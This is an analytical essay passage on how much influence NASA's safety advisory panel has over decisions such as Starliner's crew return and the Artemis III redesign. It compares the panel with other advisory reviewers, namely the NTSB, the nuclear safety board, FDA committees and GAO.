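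The ambiguity does not seem to excuse all of that time. A Type A mishap, NASA's most serious class, includes damage and mission failure costing at least $2 million, the loss of a crewed spacecraft, or an unexpected departure from controlled flight, according to *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* (2026). When NASA finally applied the label, it cited the financial damage and the loss of maneuverability, which it had known about since the day Starliner docked. The cost took longer to establish, but Isaacman put it at about 100 times the $2 million threshold.

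Precourt may have expected too much from a mishap declaration. Mishap investigators look for causes, so someone else would still have had to decide how the crew should return, and the same managers could have kept presenting the same optimistic data. Still, managers find it harder to treat people who point out a serious problem as obstacles once the agency has formally declared that there was one.

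In its annual report for 2025, the panel turned its criticism into a recommendation that NASA declare mishaps and close calls quickly, partly for public accountability, as Starlust's *Build, buy or outsource?* reported. The panel also returned to its worry about contracts, warning that NASA's growing use of service contracts was making it less clear who was responsible for safety, according to SpaceQ's *NASA faces structural and budgetary challenges in low Earth orbit*.

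### What NASA changed

NASA declared the Type A mishap on February 19, 2026, two months after the panel raised the matter in public. The panel's advice was probably not the main reason, because the investigators had recommended the same classification in the report they finished in November, and Isaacman said he was accepting their recommendation. The panel did not prompt the investigation either, since the panel's January 2025 report mentioned that NASA's leaders had already ordered one.

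The panel's influence on how NASA runs these missions is a little easier to argue for. In January 2025 it urged NASA to spell out roles and responsibilities in the Commercial Crew Program, including the use of mission management teams when something goes wrong in flight. At the panel's June 2026 meeting, member Kent Rominger reported that NASA had updated the program's governance model to clarify roles during missions. Boeing's mission managers now worked directly with NASA's, according to Spaceflight Now. These changes are close to what the panel asked for, but by then the investigators had made 61 recommendations and NASA had promised to act on them, so the panel can claim only part of the credit.

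Rominger also said that a new team would make sure a full plan for qualifying the propulsion system was in place before the next flight. NASA and Boeing had closed 22 of the 28 anomalies from the crewed flight. In September, NASA said that the next mission, Starliner-1, could fly without a crew in December 2026 or January 2027, and that astronauts would return to Starliner by 2028. By late October, Emily B was giving January as the date for the uncrewed flight.

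Boeing has added barriers against outside heat and parts that carry heat away from the thrusters, and it has changed the software to fire the thrusters less rapidly. In ground tests, they ran about 100°F cooler. Starliner-1 is meant to test these changes in space, but NASA and Boeing do not plan to finish redesigning the valve or install new crew module thrusters until after that flight. Under the current plan, the first mission to use the new valves in space will therefore carry astronauts. Ground tests may be enough to justify that, but Starliner's earlier ground tests and uncrewed flights revealed warning signs that NASA tolerated.

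Isaacman has put the burden of proof on the people who want to fly by promising that no crew will fly until engineers understand the causes, qualify the whole propulsion system and carry out the appropriate recommendations.

He has also kept the goal of having two crew providers, although NASA admitted in February that this goal had influenced engineering and operational decisions. In June the inspector general criticized the agency for authorizing Boeing flights too early. In September NASA announced that it intended to buy a fifth and sixth Starliner mission, though it does not have to authorize work on them yet. The goal does have safety value, since Wilmore and Williams got home only because NASA had a second spacecraft to carry them.

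### The burden of proof

How the crew returned depended on who had the burden of proof, because the engineers could not settle the facts in time. Suppose NASA would have accepted a 1-in-100 chance of losing the crew on the way down, and the engineers could say only that the chance was between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 20. These figures are invented, but NASA's position was similar. Neither side could prove its case from that estimate. The astronauts would therefore wait for a Dragon if supporters of a crewed return had to show that Starliner met the limit, and board Starliner if doubters had to show that it did not.

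NASA seems to have applied a different standard when it launched Starliner. Before June 2024, thrusters had failed on two flights, and NASA had test results but no full explanation for the failures. It accepted the risk, in effect letting Starliner fly because nobody had shown that the thrusters would endanger the crew. Two months after docking, NASA treated the lack of an explanation as a reason to keep people out of the capsule.

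The failures during the approach probably account for most of this change. Five lost thrusters were much harder to dismiss than a gap in the qualification data, and by August NASA's most senior officials were involved. The Dragon also made it easier to reject Starliner, because the astronauts had another way home. Before launch, NASA had the even safer option of waiting, but that would have added to the program's years of delays.

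This is also a reason not to rely on a written rule about the burden of proof. Managers can agree that safety must be proved and then accept weak proof, as NASA did when it waived the requirement for the crew module's thrusters. Someone has to see the evidence and be able to reject it.

The panel had no veto over the crew's return and did not need one. The panel wrote in its report that it had wondered early on whether NASA would seriously consider the Dragon, and that NASA then did. The panel's questions may have encouraged this, but it did not claim so, and the engineers' failure to quantify the risk was reason enough to consider the Dragon. A veto might even have made the argument worse by giving Boeing and the program another group to lobby.

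The launch is the better case for judging whether a veto would have helped, because NASA made its worst decisions before it. But the panel had given no sign that it would have blocked the launch. It had asked who was responsible for risk and accepted the answer, and seven months after the launch it still did not know why NASA had waived the thruster requirement. A right to see the data behind that waiver might have led the panel to object in time, whereas a veto alone would have left it deciding with much the same information that had reassured it before.

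## What happens to the panel's recommendations?

The panel's formal recommendations can stay open for years after NASA agrees with them, because Congress has to change a law or somebody has to build the hardware. NASA moved much faster on Artemis III, which was to be its first Moon landing since 1972. The panel called for a rethink of the mission in December 2025, and ten weeks later NASA changed it to a test flight in Earth orbit. This is the best recent evidence that the panel has changed a major decision, but NASA had several other reasons to make the change.

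### From finding to closure

The panel begins with a finding, which describes what is wrong. It then states what it wants done, explains why, and gives the recommendation a number that begins with the year, such as 2019-02-01. NASA replies, and the panel decides when to close the recommendation. The panel's annual report lists the recommendations still open and those it closed during the year.

NASA's reply to a recommendation can be hard to classify as a yes or a no. In 2021, the panel asked for a "board of directors", and NASA concurred with the intent of the request but not with the need for a new board. The panel had already written that the board need not be a new or separate forum, so the two sides disagreed less than the reply suggests. NASA promised that its leaders would act as such a board in their existing meetings. The panel kept the recommendation open despite NASA's progress,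 so NASA has not necessarily ignored a recommendation that remains open.

The table shows five recommendations from the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel's report for 2024. Each recommendation's age is measured from the year in its number.

| Recommendation | Addressed to | Status at the end of 2024 | Age | What was still missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revise the rules on investigating spaceflight accidents | NASA, though only Congress can change the law | Open | 9 years | A process that satisfied NASA, Congress and the panel |
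| Replace the space station's spacesuits | NASA | Open | 5 years | A company to develop the new suit |
| Name a lead agency for civil space traffic | Congress | Closed | 4 years | The full handover from the military |
| Manage risk through a "board of directors" | NASA | Open | 3 years | Lasting changes in how leaders work |
| Plan and fund a safe end for the space station | NASA | Closed | 2 years | The vehicle itself |

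The panel closed only two recommendations in 2024, which is too few to establish a typical time to closure. The open ones are also a misleading sample, because slow cases stay on the list longest. Suppose the panel made ten recommendations every year, and NASA took one year to deal with nine of them and ten years to deal with the other. At any time, nineteen would be open and ten of those would be slow cases, even though only one in ten recommendations was slow.

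A fair average would require following every recommendation through successive annual reports. Minutes of the panel's public meetings would help. NASA's *ASAP Minutes from Public Meetings* page has a notice of a May 2026 meeting, but the latest minutes there are from February 2024.

The panel closes a recommendation, and stops tracking it, when it judges that the response is sufficient or that events have overtaken it. The work may still be unfinished. In 2020 the panel asked Congress to choose an agency to manage civil space traffic and to give it authority, resources and immunity from lawsuits. The panel closed the recommendation in 2024, after Congress had funded an office in the Department of Commerce to do the job. The military was still handing over its responsibilities at the time, and the panel did not mention immunity in its reasons for closing the recommendation.

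Closure also does not prove that the panel's advice caused the result. A White House directive had recommended the Department of Commerce for this role in 2018, two years before the panel made its recommendation.

### Accident law, spacesuits and the end of the space station

The oldest of the five recommendations, from 2015, concerns the NASA Authorization Act of 2005. As the panel read it, the act requires a Presidential Commission to investigate whenever NASA loses a crew, or loses a crewed vehicle even if nobody is hurt. That made sense for the shuttle and the space station, which were national assets. But the President would also have to appoint a commission if a commercial capsule that NASA did not plan to reuse sank after its crew had been safely recovered. The panel thought this excessive and wanted the language reviewed.

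NASA concurred in April 2016 and began discussing possible changes with the Federal Aviation Administration and the National Transportation Safety Board. It sent the panel its assessment of the options in March 2017. The panel replied in September and later suggested alternatives, and NASA responded again in March 2018. In January 2025, more than four years after NASA began launching astronauts on commercial capsules, the panel reported that NASA and Congress were still working on a satisfactory process.

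Congress was the main obstacle, since NASA cannot amend a statute. But NASA did not need a new law to meet the panel's request that it add details to its own procedures "well before any actual flights", including how much damage to a vehicle should trigger an investigation. NASA's inspector general later attributed the agency's slow classification of the Starliner mishap to ambiguous reporting requirements. The ambiguities may not be the same ones, but the panel had identified this kind of problem nine years before Starliner flew with a crew.

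NASA depended on a supplier to carry out the panel's spacesuit recommendation. In 2019 the panel concluded that the suits astronauts wore outside the space station were past their design life. The design was about 40 years old, and the makers of several critical components, including the fabric, had gone out of business. NASA had found ingenious ways to keep the suits usable and planned to extend their use to 2028. The panel asked for an immediate transition to a new suit "before the risk to EVA [spacewalks] becomes unmanageable".

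By 2023 NASA had a contract that covered a replacement for the station's suits. The contractor withdrew in 2024, so nobody was developing the new suit for NASA, and the panel was waiting for a new briefing. NASA had agreed with the panel and acted, though not immediately, but its astronauts were still using the old suits five years later.

The panel had been worried about the end of the space station since 2012. The station is large enough that parts of it could reach the ground, so NASA needs to steer it to a safe place when it comes down. The panel first made a formal recommendation asking NASA to estimate the danger to people on the ground and set a timeline for building the means to control the descent. It closed that recommendation because the parties had agreed on an approach in principle and a final agreement seemed imminent. (The panel dates the closure to 2020, but the recommendation's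 number begins with 2021, so one of the two is probably a misprint.)

The agreement was further off than the panel had thought. In more detailed talks, the station's partners found technical and operational problems, and in 2022 the panel made a new recommendation, this time for an "executable and appropriately budgeted" plan that would also work in an emergency.

In June 2024 NASA funded a contract with SpaceX for a vehicle to deorbit the International Space Station, based on the cargo version of its Dragon capsule. The vehicle is due to launch in mid-2029, before the station's planned retirement in 2030. Until then, NASA has an emergency protocol and intends to keep extra propellant on the station. The panel closed its deorbit recommendation twelve years after first raising the concern.

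Funding made the difference here, because NASA had long accepted that it needed a controlled descent. The panel had also learned to ask for more than an agreement in principle. Even so, it closed the recommendation five years before the vehicle was due to fly, and a year later NASA's summary of the panel's next report listed deorbit planning among the agency's significant challenges. In October 2026, the panel was concerned about SpaceX's plan to phase out its Falcon rockets and Dragon spacecraft. The deorbit vehicle is a modified Dragon, so this plan is another reason to keep watching the issue, even though the panel has formally closed it twice.

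### Artemis III

Artemis is NASA's program to return astronauts to the Moon. They leave Earth in the Orion capsule on NASA's Space Launch System rocket, and a separate lander takes them to the surface and back. SpaceX and Blue Origin are each developing a lander. Until February 2026, NASA planned to go directly from Artemis II, a crewed flight around the Moon, to a landing on Artemis III.

The panel thought Artemis III, as then planned, was too big a step. The mission would have been the first operational flight of SpaceX's lander, a version of its Starship, which has to refuel in space. It would also have been the first landing near the Moon's south pole, the first time Orion docked with the lander in lunar orbit, and the first use of new spacesuits from Axiom Space. The panel called this a "stacking of firsts", according to *NASA Safety Panel Warns of “High Risk” for Artemis III*. It also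 thought that having the lander ready within the next few years was "probably not achievable".

According to isstracker.pl's *NASA safety panel recommends review of Artemis plans*, the panel had raised the number of firsts in the mission as an issue in its report for 2023. At a public meeting on December 19, 2025, the panel recommended that NASA re-examine the mission's objectives and possibly its architecture, the combination of vehicles and maneuvers NASA would use. NASA released the panel's annual report, which included the formal recommendation, on February 25, 2026.

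On February 27 Administrator Jared Isaacman announced that Artemis III would stay in Earth orbit. Its crew would practice docking with one or both landers in 2027, and Artemis IV would make the first landing in 2028. According to CBS News' *NASA announces major overhaul of Artemis moon program amid safety concerns, delays*, the new plan appeared to address many of the panel's core concerns.

The two-day interval means little, because redesigning a Moon program takes longer than that. Isaacman said NASA had been discussing the strategy with industry for several weeks. Those talks could easily have begun after the panel's December meeting, so the panel could have influenced the strategy.

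Isaacman did not give the panel that credit. When NASA released the annual report, he said the agency was "already on the path to implementing change" and that the report added urgency. Two days later he said he could not claim that NASA and the panel had collaborated, because "these were all pretty obvious observations". But according to *NASA Makes a “Course Correction” for the Artemis Program* (2026), he also said he had told the panel in recent conversations that he agreed with every point it raised. So he had heard its arguments directly, even if he had reached the same conclusions without them. His account also cannot settle the question because an Administrator has some interest in presenting a bold decision as his own.

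There is a good deal of support for it, though. The Space Review's *Accelerating Artemis* (2026) pointed out that neither lander had any chance of being ready for a crewed landing in 2027. To fly Artemis III that year, NASA had to give it a different objective. Isaacman did want to fly sooner. He blamed the gap of more than three years between launches for the recurrence of leaks and other Artemis I problems on Artemis II, and he wanted a launch about every ten months to keep the launch teams in practice.

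NASA officials said the idea had been around the agency for quite some time, and that a December executive order and new money from Congress had made it possible. Congress had added $4.1 billion the previous summer for the Artemis IV and V rockets.

There were other critics too. Wayne Hale, a former shuttle program manager who had led a NASA Advisory Council committee for a decade, said the council had for years recommended at least one launch a year. He also said it had always troubled him that no flight would test the lander before a landing. NASA's inspector general had finished a critical report on the landers before Isaacman announced the change, although it came out only in March. Several reviewers found similar faults, which supports Isaacman's claim that the faults were obvious.

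The timing also suggests that the panel's advice did not play a large role. NASA kept the old plan for about two years after the panel objected to it in its report for 2023. By February 2026, NASA had a new Administrator and new money, and its landers were further behind schedule, while the panel's advice had changed much less. The advice may have contributed to the decision, but it had not been enough to change the plan before.

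A rough calculation shows why it matters what NASA would have done without the panel's advice. Suppose NASA had an 80 percent chance of changing Artemis III without the advice and a 90 percent chance with it. Given that NASA made the change, the chance that it would not have made it without the advice is (90 − 80) / 90, or about 11 percent. This assumes that the advice never dissuaded NASA from a change it would otherwise have made.

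NASA withheld commercial crew information for years, then handed over part of it after the panel threatened to report the refusal. If NASA had a 10 percent chance of releasing the information then without the threat and an 80 percent chance with it, the same calculation gives 88 percent. These figures are all invented, but they show how the panel can deserve far more credit in one case than in the other, even when NASA follows its advice in both.

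NASA's internal papers could help show how much the panel influenced the change to Artemis III. If planners had settled on a test in Earth orbit before December 19, the panel's formal recommendation cannot have caused the change, although its earlier reports might have. A January memo citing the recommendation as a reason for the change would be strong evidence that it contributed. Without such papers, the most likely answer is that the panel made the decision somewhat easier to make and defend.

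Members of Congress could use the panel's advice to judge the new plan without knowing why Isaacman had made the change. Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, welcomed the plan and said it appeared consistent with the panel's advice. The committee's Republican chairman, Brian Babin, supported more frequent launches but asked how NASA would address the panel's recurring findings.

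### Artemis II and its heat shield

The panel was much less worried about Artemis II. It expressed confidence in NASA's "disciplined handling of known technical risks" and made only one recommendation, that the Flight Readiness Review give special attention to whether the mission management team was ready. Some outside experts thought NASA should not put a crew on the flight.

They objected to Orion's heat shield, which protects the capsule as it reenters the atmosphere. In *Artemis II’s return to Earth will test Orion’s biggest flaw*, Wattles traced the trouble to a change in how NASA used a material called Avcoat. On the Apollo capsules and a 2014 Orion test capsule, technicians had applied it in a honeycomb structure that was slow and difficult to make. For the Artemis flights, NASA switched to large blocks, which were easier to produce. The material is supposed to wear away in a controlled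 way, but chunks of it broke off on the uncrewed Artemis I flight in 2022.

NASA had fitted the Artemis II capsule with a nearly identical heat shield before Artemis I flew. After an investigation, it decided to keep that heat shield and change the capsule's path through the atmosphere. NASA said its flight data showed that a crew on Artemis I would have been safe. It also said that changing how it made the heat shield's blocks would have introduced new uncertainties.

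Charlie Camarda, a heat shield expert and former astronaut, called the plan to fly a crew "crazy". He belonged to a group of former NASA employees who opposed it, and he said he had spent months trying to get the agency's leaders to listen. Danny Olivas, another former astronaut, had served on the independent team that reviewed NASA's investigation. He said the spacecraft had "a deviant heat shield" that NASA would not have wanted to give its astronauts, but he believed NASA understood the problem well enough to fly.

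NASA flew the mission, and the crew splashed down safely on April 10, 2026, according to *'Cabin leak suspected'*. As with Discovery in 2006, the safe return does not settle who was right about the risk. It also doesn't show how much influence the panel had, because NASA and the panel agreed. The panel's confidence may have made it easier for NASA to resist the critics, but NASA had decided to keep the heat shield well over a year before the panel published its report. The panel would almost certainly not have stopped the flight even if it had a veto. Camarda's group might have, so the effect of a veto would have depended on which experts held it.

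### Artemis IV

NASA moved the landing from Artemis III to Artemis IV, and many of the risks that had worried the panel moved with it. On October 22, 2026, the panel said it would soon open a recommendation that NASA re-examine the objectives, and potentially the architecture, of Artemis IV and later missions. The wording is close to that of its Artemis III recommendation from ten months earlier.

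The table shows where NASA planned to try the main firsts as of late October.

| First | Where NASA plans to try it |
|---|---|
| Orion docking with the landers | Artemis III, in Earth orbit, with test versions of both |
| Astronauts inside a lander | Artemis III, but only in Blue Origin's; the Starship will have no crew cabin |
| Large-scale refueling in space | An uncrewed SpaceX demonstration in early 2027 |
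| Landing on the Moon | Uncrewed tests by both companies before astronauts land |
| Liftoff from the Moon and return to lunar orbit | Artemis IV, unless a company chooses to test it earlier |

The Earth-orbit flight will therefore mainly test docking, leaving most of what is new about the landing to uncrewed tests or Artemis IV itself. Panel member Charlie Precourt objected that NASA required each design to complete only one uncrewed landing, followed by an engine restart. NASA does not require the lander to return to lunar orbit in a test before two astronauts depend on it to do so.

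He also worried about propellant. The Apollo landers used propellants that ignite on contact with each other, but the new landers use very cold liquids that nobody has used on the Moon's surface. The crew would also have fewer ways to abort the mission than Apollo crews did.

Precourt said the panel had been told that it would take 22 launches to supply the propellant SpaceX's lander needs to reach lunar orbit. Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, replied on X that it would take six to eight, not 22, as *NASA Safety Panel Concerned About Artemis IV, Future Access to LEO* reported. In March the estimate had been 10 to 20 tanker flights, according to Spaceflight Now's *NASA inspector general assesses agency’s management of moon lander risk* (2026).

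The estimates may differ so much because they rest on different assumptions about how much propellant each tanker delivers and how much evaporates in orbit. Suppose an orbiting depot has to hold 1,000 tons. If each tanker brings 150 tons and nothing evaporates, SpaceX needs seven flights. If each brings 100 tons, one flies every week, and the depot loses 40 tons between flights, SpaceX needs sixteen. Flying twice a week would halve the loss between flights and reduce the number to thirteen.

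These quantities are also invented, and the real ones are uncertain. When the inspector general reported, SpaceX had not publicly explained how it would limit evaporation or demonstrated large-scale refueling in orbit.

Musk may be right. He runs the company building the tankers and presumably knows its plans better than the panel's part-time members do. But he also has a reason to be optimistic, and even if only six refueling flights are needed, no one has yet done one at this scale. His correction does not address the panel's concerns about landing tests, liftoff or the polar terrain.

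Other reviewers share some of those concerns. *NASA IG Applauds NASA Contracting for Artemis HLS* describes the inspector general's worry that the 171-foot Starship could tip over on rough ground. Its crew would also have to ride an elevator 115 feet back up to their cabin, and they would have no other way in if it failed. In July, former Administrator Jim Bridenstine questioned the designs of the commercial landers, according to *'That's going to come back and bite us'* (Dinner, 2026).

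The day after the panel's October meeting, NASA said it still planned an Artemis landing in 2028 and would wait as long as possible before choosing between the two landers, according to CBS News' *NASA says Artemis program adjustments improve shot at 2028 moon landing*. Waiting could reduce the pressure to fly a lander that isn't ready, as long as the other one is. But Blue Origin was still recovering from a May explosion that had heavily damaged its launch pad, and SpaceX had put a Starship into orbit only once.

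In his prepared remarks that day, Isaacman rejected the belief that "more time, more money, and flying less somehow make our work safer" (Cowing, 2026, *Comments By NASA Administrator Jared Isaacman On 23 October 2026*). He may not have meant the panel, which had asked for a "consistent cadence" of flights. The two sides agree that NASA should fly regularly but differ over how much it has to test before a Moon landing.

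NASA had made no obvious concession to the panel by late November. *Artemis III Astronaut Andre Douglas Visits VAB* (2026), NASA's caption to a photograph taken on November 17, still described Artemis IV as the return to the lunar surface. But the panel had said only that it would open its recommendation soon, so NASA may not yet have had a formal recommendation to answer.

That month, the Russian-language article *NASA отказалось от второй стартовой платформы SLS и меняет ракету* (2026) reported that NASA also had not decided which upper stage Artemis IV would use. Artemis III no longer needs one, so NASA could save its last stage of the current type for the Artemis IV landing. The alternative is a longer version of the Centaur V, which is still in development and would add another first to the mission.

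## Do advisory reviewers in other fields change decisions?

American agencies follow most of the formal advice they get from official reviewers, usually between 70 and 90 percent where someone has kept count. But an agency can follow advice without being influenced by it, and the percentages obscure the expensive recommendations on which reviewers and agencies disagree. Reviewers also can't change decisions unless agencies consult them and show them the evidence. In 2025 the Food and Drug Administration consulted its outside advisers less often, and in 2026 the Department of Energy withheld safety information from its own advisers.

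### Accident investigators

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates every civil aviation accident in the United States and significant accidents on railroads, highways, waterways and pipelines. It determines the probable cause and recommends changes, but it cannot order anyone to make them. Federal law requires the Secretary of Transportation to answer each recommendation to the department in writing within 90 days and to give reasons for any refusal. Airlines, manufacturers and state governments have no such duty.

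The NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025* lists 113 recommendations that the board closed that year with an acceptable response and 12 that it closed with an unacceptable one, an acceptance rate of 90 percent. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendations* page gives 67 and 9 for the same year, or 88 percent. According to the page, the board counts a closed recommendation once for each recipient, so one recommendation to all fifty states could count fifty times. Differences in applying that rule might explain why the totals differ.

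Both rates leave out recommendations that are still open, so an agency can refuse a recommendation for years without lowering its acceptance rate, as long as the NTSB does not close it as unacceptable. In 2025 the NTSB closed five recommendations to the Federal Railroad Administration as acceptable and none as unacceptable, an acceptance rate of 100%. Another 38 remained open with a response that the board considered unacceptable. *Investigative report examines FRA inaction on safety recommendations* (2026) cites a journalism center's finding that the railroad agency had acted on only five of 81 recommendations.

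At the end of 2025, 197 NTSB recommendations to the Transportation Department's agencies and the Coast Guard were open with unacceptable responses. Sixty of them were addressed to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). During the year, the NTSB closed nine recommendations to the FAA as acceptable and six as unacceptable. *Up in the Air*, a journalistic investigation by the Arnolt Center, reports that since 2000 nearly a quarter of the board's recommendations to the FAA had been either refused or replaced by a new recommendation after another crash.

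The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation Acceptance Rates by Year* (2009) shows a rate between 80.5 and 82.5 percent in every year from 1988 to 2008. Such small variation suggests that the rates are cumulative, in which case they would hardly change even if agencies rejected most of one year's recommendations.

The NTSB's best-known expensive recommendation was for positive train control, which automatically brakes a train before it can pass a stop signal or take a curve too fast. The NTSB began asking for this kind of protection after two commuter trains collided head-on at Darien, Connecticut, in 1969. The railroad regulator declined for decades to require it, mainly because of the cost. Congress required it in 2008, weeks after a commuter train ran a red signal at Chatsworth, California, and hit a freight train, killing 25 people. The railroads finished installing the system at the end of 2020.

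A tally of accepted recommendations would count this as a success, even though adoption took half a century and Congress acted only after a disaster. The NTSB deserves credit for having a remedy ready when Congress wanted one. But the regulator had some grounds for refusing. When it wrote the rule Congress had demanded, it estimated that the system would cost about twenty times as much as its safety benefits were worth. Unlike the regulator, the NTSB does not have to choose between one safety measure and another that might save more lives for the same money.

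Advice can also work quickly. In January 2025 an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. The NTSB issued urgent recommendations in March, and the Secretary of Transportation acted on them immediately, according to the board. The crash was still in the news then, and the Secretary had the power to make the changes. The final report in January 2026 made 50 more recommendations. Six months later the board's chair publicly insisted that all of them had to be carried out (Homendy, 2026, *Statement from NTSB Chairwoman Jennifer Homendy on the open recommendations*).

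### Nuclear weapons sites

The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board oversees safety at the plants and laboratories where the Department of Energy makes and maintains nuclear weapons. The board's *Annual Directives Letter* (2026) restates its legal mandate to review the department's safety standards and recommend measures that "ensure adequate protection of public health and safety". The board cannot impose those measures or close a plant.

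Congress did give it a much stronger duty to respond than the NASA panel has. Under the Atomic Energy Act, the procedure runs as follows:

1. The board publishes a recommendation and invites public comment.
2. The Secretary of Energy has 45 days, or 90 with an extension, to accept or reject it in writing, and must publish the answer.
3. If the Secretary rejects any of it, the board may reaffirm the recommendation, and the Secretary must then publish a final decision with reasons.
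4. If the Secretary accepts, the department has 90 days, or 135 with an extension, to produce a plan. It then has a year to carry out the plan or explain the delay to Congress.

The department has used all of these steps. In April 2011 the board reaffirmed its recommendation on how the department decides that the public is adequately protected. The Department of Energy's *DOE Final Decision in Response to Recommendation 2010–1* (2011) then publicly set out the Secretary's decision and reasoning. The Department of Energy (2024) later published the Secretary's acceptance of a recommendation on moving dangerous materials within its sites. The Secretary took 85 days to accept it, and the plan came out that October, so the department took about as long as the law allows at each step.

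The board makes too few formal recommendations for an acceptance rate to mean much. The labels "accepted" and "rejected" are also poor guides to what happened next, as two of the recommendations show.

In 2019 the board recommended better protection for workers near the tritium facilities at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina, where a severe accident could expose them to large doses of radioactive gas. The department rejected the recommendation, but the board kept some influence by requiring an annual report on the department's own safety improvements there.

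The other recommendation, in 2020, concerned the department's nuclear safety rules. The department promised to act and drew up a plan with 17 milestones. The Department of Energy's *FY 2025 DOE Activities Relating to the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2026) records that the department completed 11 before October 2024 and then announced delays to three others. In January 2026, the board's Patricia Lee complained in *Report to Congress* that the department had still not delivered promised work. Six months later it still had not, and it was revising many of its safety rules without showing the board the drafts.

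The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2026) told Congress in a July report that its difficulties in getting information were "the most significant in its history". The Department of Energy had explicitly denied eight requests in six months, including some for access to meetings and reports that had long been open to the board's staff. Officials called some of the material "pre-decisional", the word NASA had used when it kept certification plans from the panel. They also withheld the technical reviews behind two permanent exemptions from basic nuclear safety requirements at the Pantex Plant in Texas, where workers assemble and dismantle warheads.

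As a result, the board could not review the electrical testers that Pantex uses to keep stray current away from nuclear explosives. The Secretary did not answer the board's April letter about the denials. ExchangeMonitor's *DOE still restricting access to DNFSB, board says* (2026) also reported the board's view that the department was not keeping to a 2022 agreement on access.

The law entitles this board to "prompt and unfettered access", while the NASA panel has no statutory right to documents. For most of three decades the department cooperated, which suggests the right was worth having. But when the Secretary ignores the board, it can complain to Congress, which is much the same remedy the panel has. The board was also in a weak position to press its case, because it had lost its quorum, as the American Nuclear Society's *DNFSB’s Summers ends board tenure, extending agency’s loss of quorum*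 reported, and Lee signed the July report alone.

### Drug advisory committees

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies may sell new drugs in the United States. It can ask a committee of outside experts to discuss an application in public and vote on it, but the vote does not bind the agency. By law, the FDA has 90 days after a committee's recommendation to tell the affected parties its decision, or why it has not made one, and it must record the reasons for its decision. For a new active ingredient, it must consult a committee or explain in its decision letter why it did not.

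The FDA's advisory committees provide the best data on advice, because each vote is a clear answer to a question the agency must then decide. Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, examined 409 meetings held between 2010 and 2021. After excluding ties and votes that a later meeting had reversed, they found that the FDA's action agreed with the majority in 262 of 298 votes, or 88 percent. *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021* found 85 percent agreement.

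The FDA looks more lenient than its advisers when its decisions are counted over a longer period. A year after the votes on new drugs, the agency had approved 85 percent of those the committees supported and withheld approval from 88 percent of those they opposed, so it departed from positive and negative votes at similar rates. By November 2022, it had approved 97 percent of the drugs the committees supported and a third of those they opposed, and most disagreements were approvals after a negative vote.

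Many of those approvals weren't really overrides. Drugs approved after a negative vote took a median of 700 days to win approval, compared with 74 days after a positive vote. Companies may have produced new evidence in the meantime. But the FDA seldom asked the committees to review any new evidence, so nobody knows how many advisers would have changed their minds.

An earlier study by Zhang, Schwartz and Ross, *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (2019), pointed the other way. It covered 2008 to 2015 and found that the FDA was less likely to approve new products than its committees were to recommend approval. According to RAPS's *When FDA and advisory committees disagree*, the agency disagreed with 22 percent of recommendations and was more restrictive than the committee in three-quarters of those cases. The 2019 study followed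 each decision for only a year, as Daval and colleagues noted, so it missed most of the late approvals.

The most notorious override was the FDA's 2021 approval of aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug sold as Aduhelm, after ten of the eleven committee members voted against it. Several members resigned in protest, according to the Coalition for Healthcare Communication's *Only 6 Percent of Novel Drug Approvals in 2021 Involved Advisory Committee* (2022). One of them, Aaron Kesselheim of Harvard Medical School, said it might be the worst approval decision he could remember. He later helped write the study of the 409 meetings, so that study is not entirely the work of disinterested observers, although its data are public.

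An agency that doesn't want its advisers to contradict it can skip the vote, which is easier than overriding one. The share of newly approved drugs that had gone before an FDA advisory committee fell from 55 percent in 2010 to 6 percent in 2021. In September 2025 the FDA's head of drug regulation, George Tidmarsh, proposed to stop asking committees about individual drugs. KFF Health News' *Under Trump, FDA Seeks To Abandon Expert Reviews of New Drugs* reports that he would rather have them study general questions, such as what a trial for a particular disease should measure. He was right that this could be more efficient, since the meetings take a great deal of work and a good general answer could help with many applications. But general advice would not show the public when the FDA was about to approve a drug its own experts opposed.

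Tidmarsh left that November. McKenzie's *First FDA ODAC meeting without Pazdur highlights conceptual challenges with trial* reported that the FDA held no drug committee meetings for nine months, until April 30, 2026, when its cancer advisers voted 6–3 against one AstraZeneca drug and 7–1 for another.

The FDA went against three of its advisory committees' seven votes in 2025, compared with 16 percent of votes in the previous five years, according to a count by the investment bank Jefferies reported in BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025*. Two of the three were approvals after negative votes. Seven votes are too few to show that the agency's attitude changed. If it still had a 16 percent chance of disagreeing with each vote, it would go against three or more of seven in about one year out of eleven. The fall in the number of meetings is better evidence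 that the advisers were losing influence.

### Congress's auditors

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal programs for Congress. It has a legal right to agency records but cannot make an agency change anything. Within 180 days of a report, the head of the agency must tell Congress in writing what the agency has done about each recommendation.

GAO calculates the share of its recommendations from five years earlier that agencies have carried out. This is the fairest of the four counting methods because every recommendation gets the same amount of time, and an agency cannot improve its score by leaving one open forever. But GAO itself decides whether an agency has done enough, and it counts a minor paperwork change the same as a program redesign.

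By that measure, agencies across the government had implemented 77 percent of GAO's recommendations, and NASA had implemented 72 percent, according to GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026). GAO sent this letter to NASA Administrator Jared Isaacman on August 12, 2026, when NASA had 46 open recommendations. GAO gave priority to four of them, including three still unimplemented from its letter a year earlier.

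One issue GAO raised under this heading dates from December 2019, when it asked NASA to estimate the full cost of the Artemis III mission. NASA never did, and it has since changed Artemis III from a Moon landing to a test in Earth orbit. Congress therefore never had the estimate while the original plan was in place. The estimate would have cost little to produce, and NASA may have been more worried about what Congress would do with it.

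The letter is not binding, but GAO sent copies to the relevant congressional committees and listed steps Congress could take, such as writing a recommendation into law, holding hearings or withholding money. GAO has sent such letters to agency heads since 2015, according to *GAO Urges NASA Action on Operational Oversight Reported in 2025* (Bennet, 2026).

### What acceptance rates leave out

| Reviewer | Duty to respond | Rate | What the rate counts |
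|---|---|---|---|
| NTSB | Transportation Secretary, within 90 days | 88 or 90 percent in 2025 | Recommendations closed that year, by recipient |
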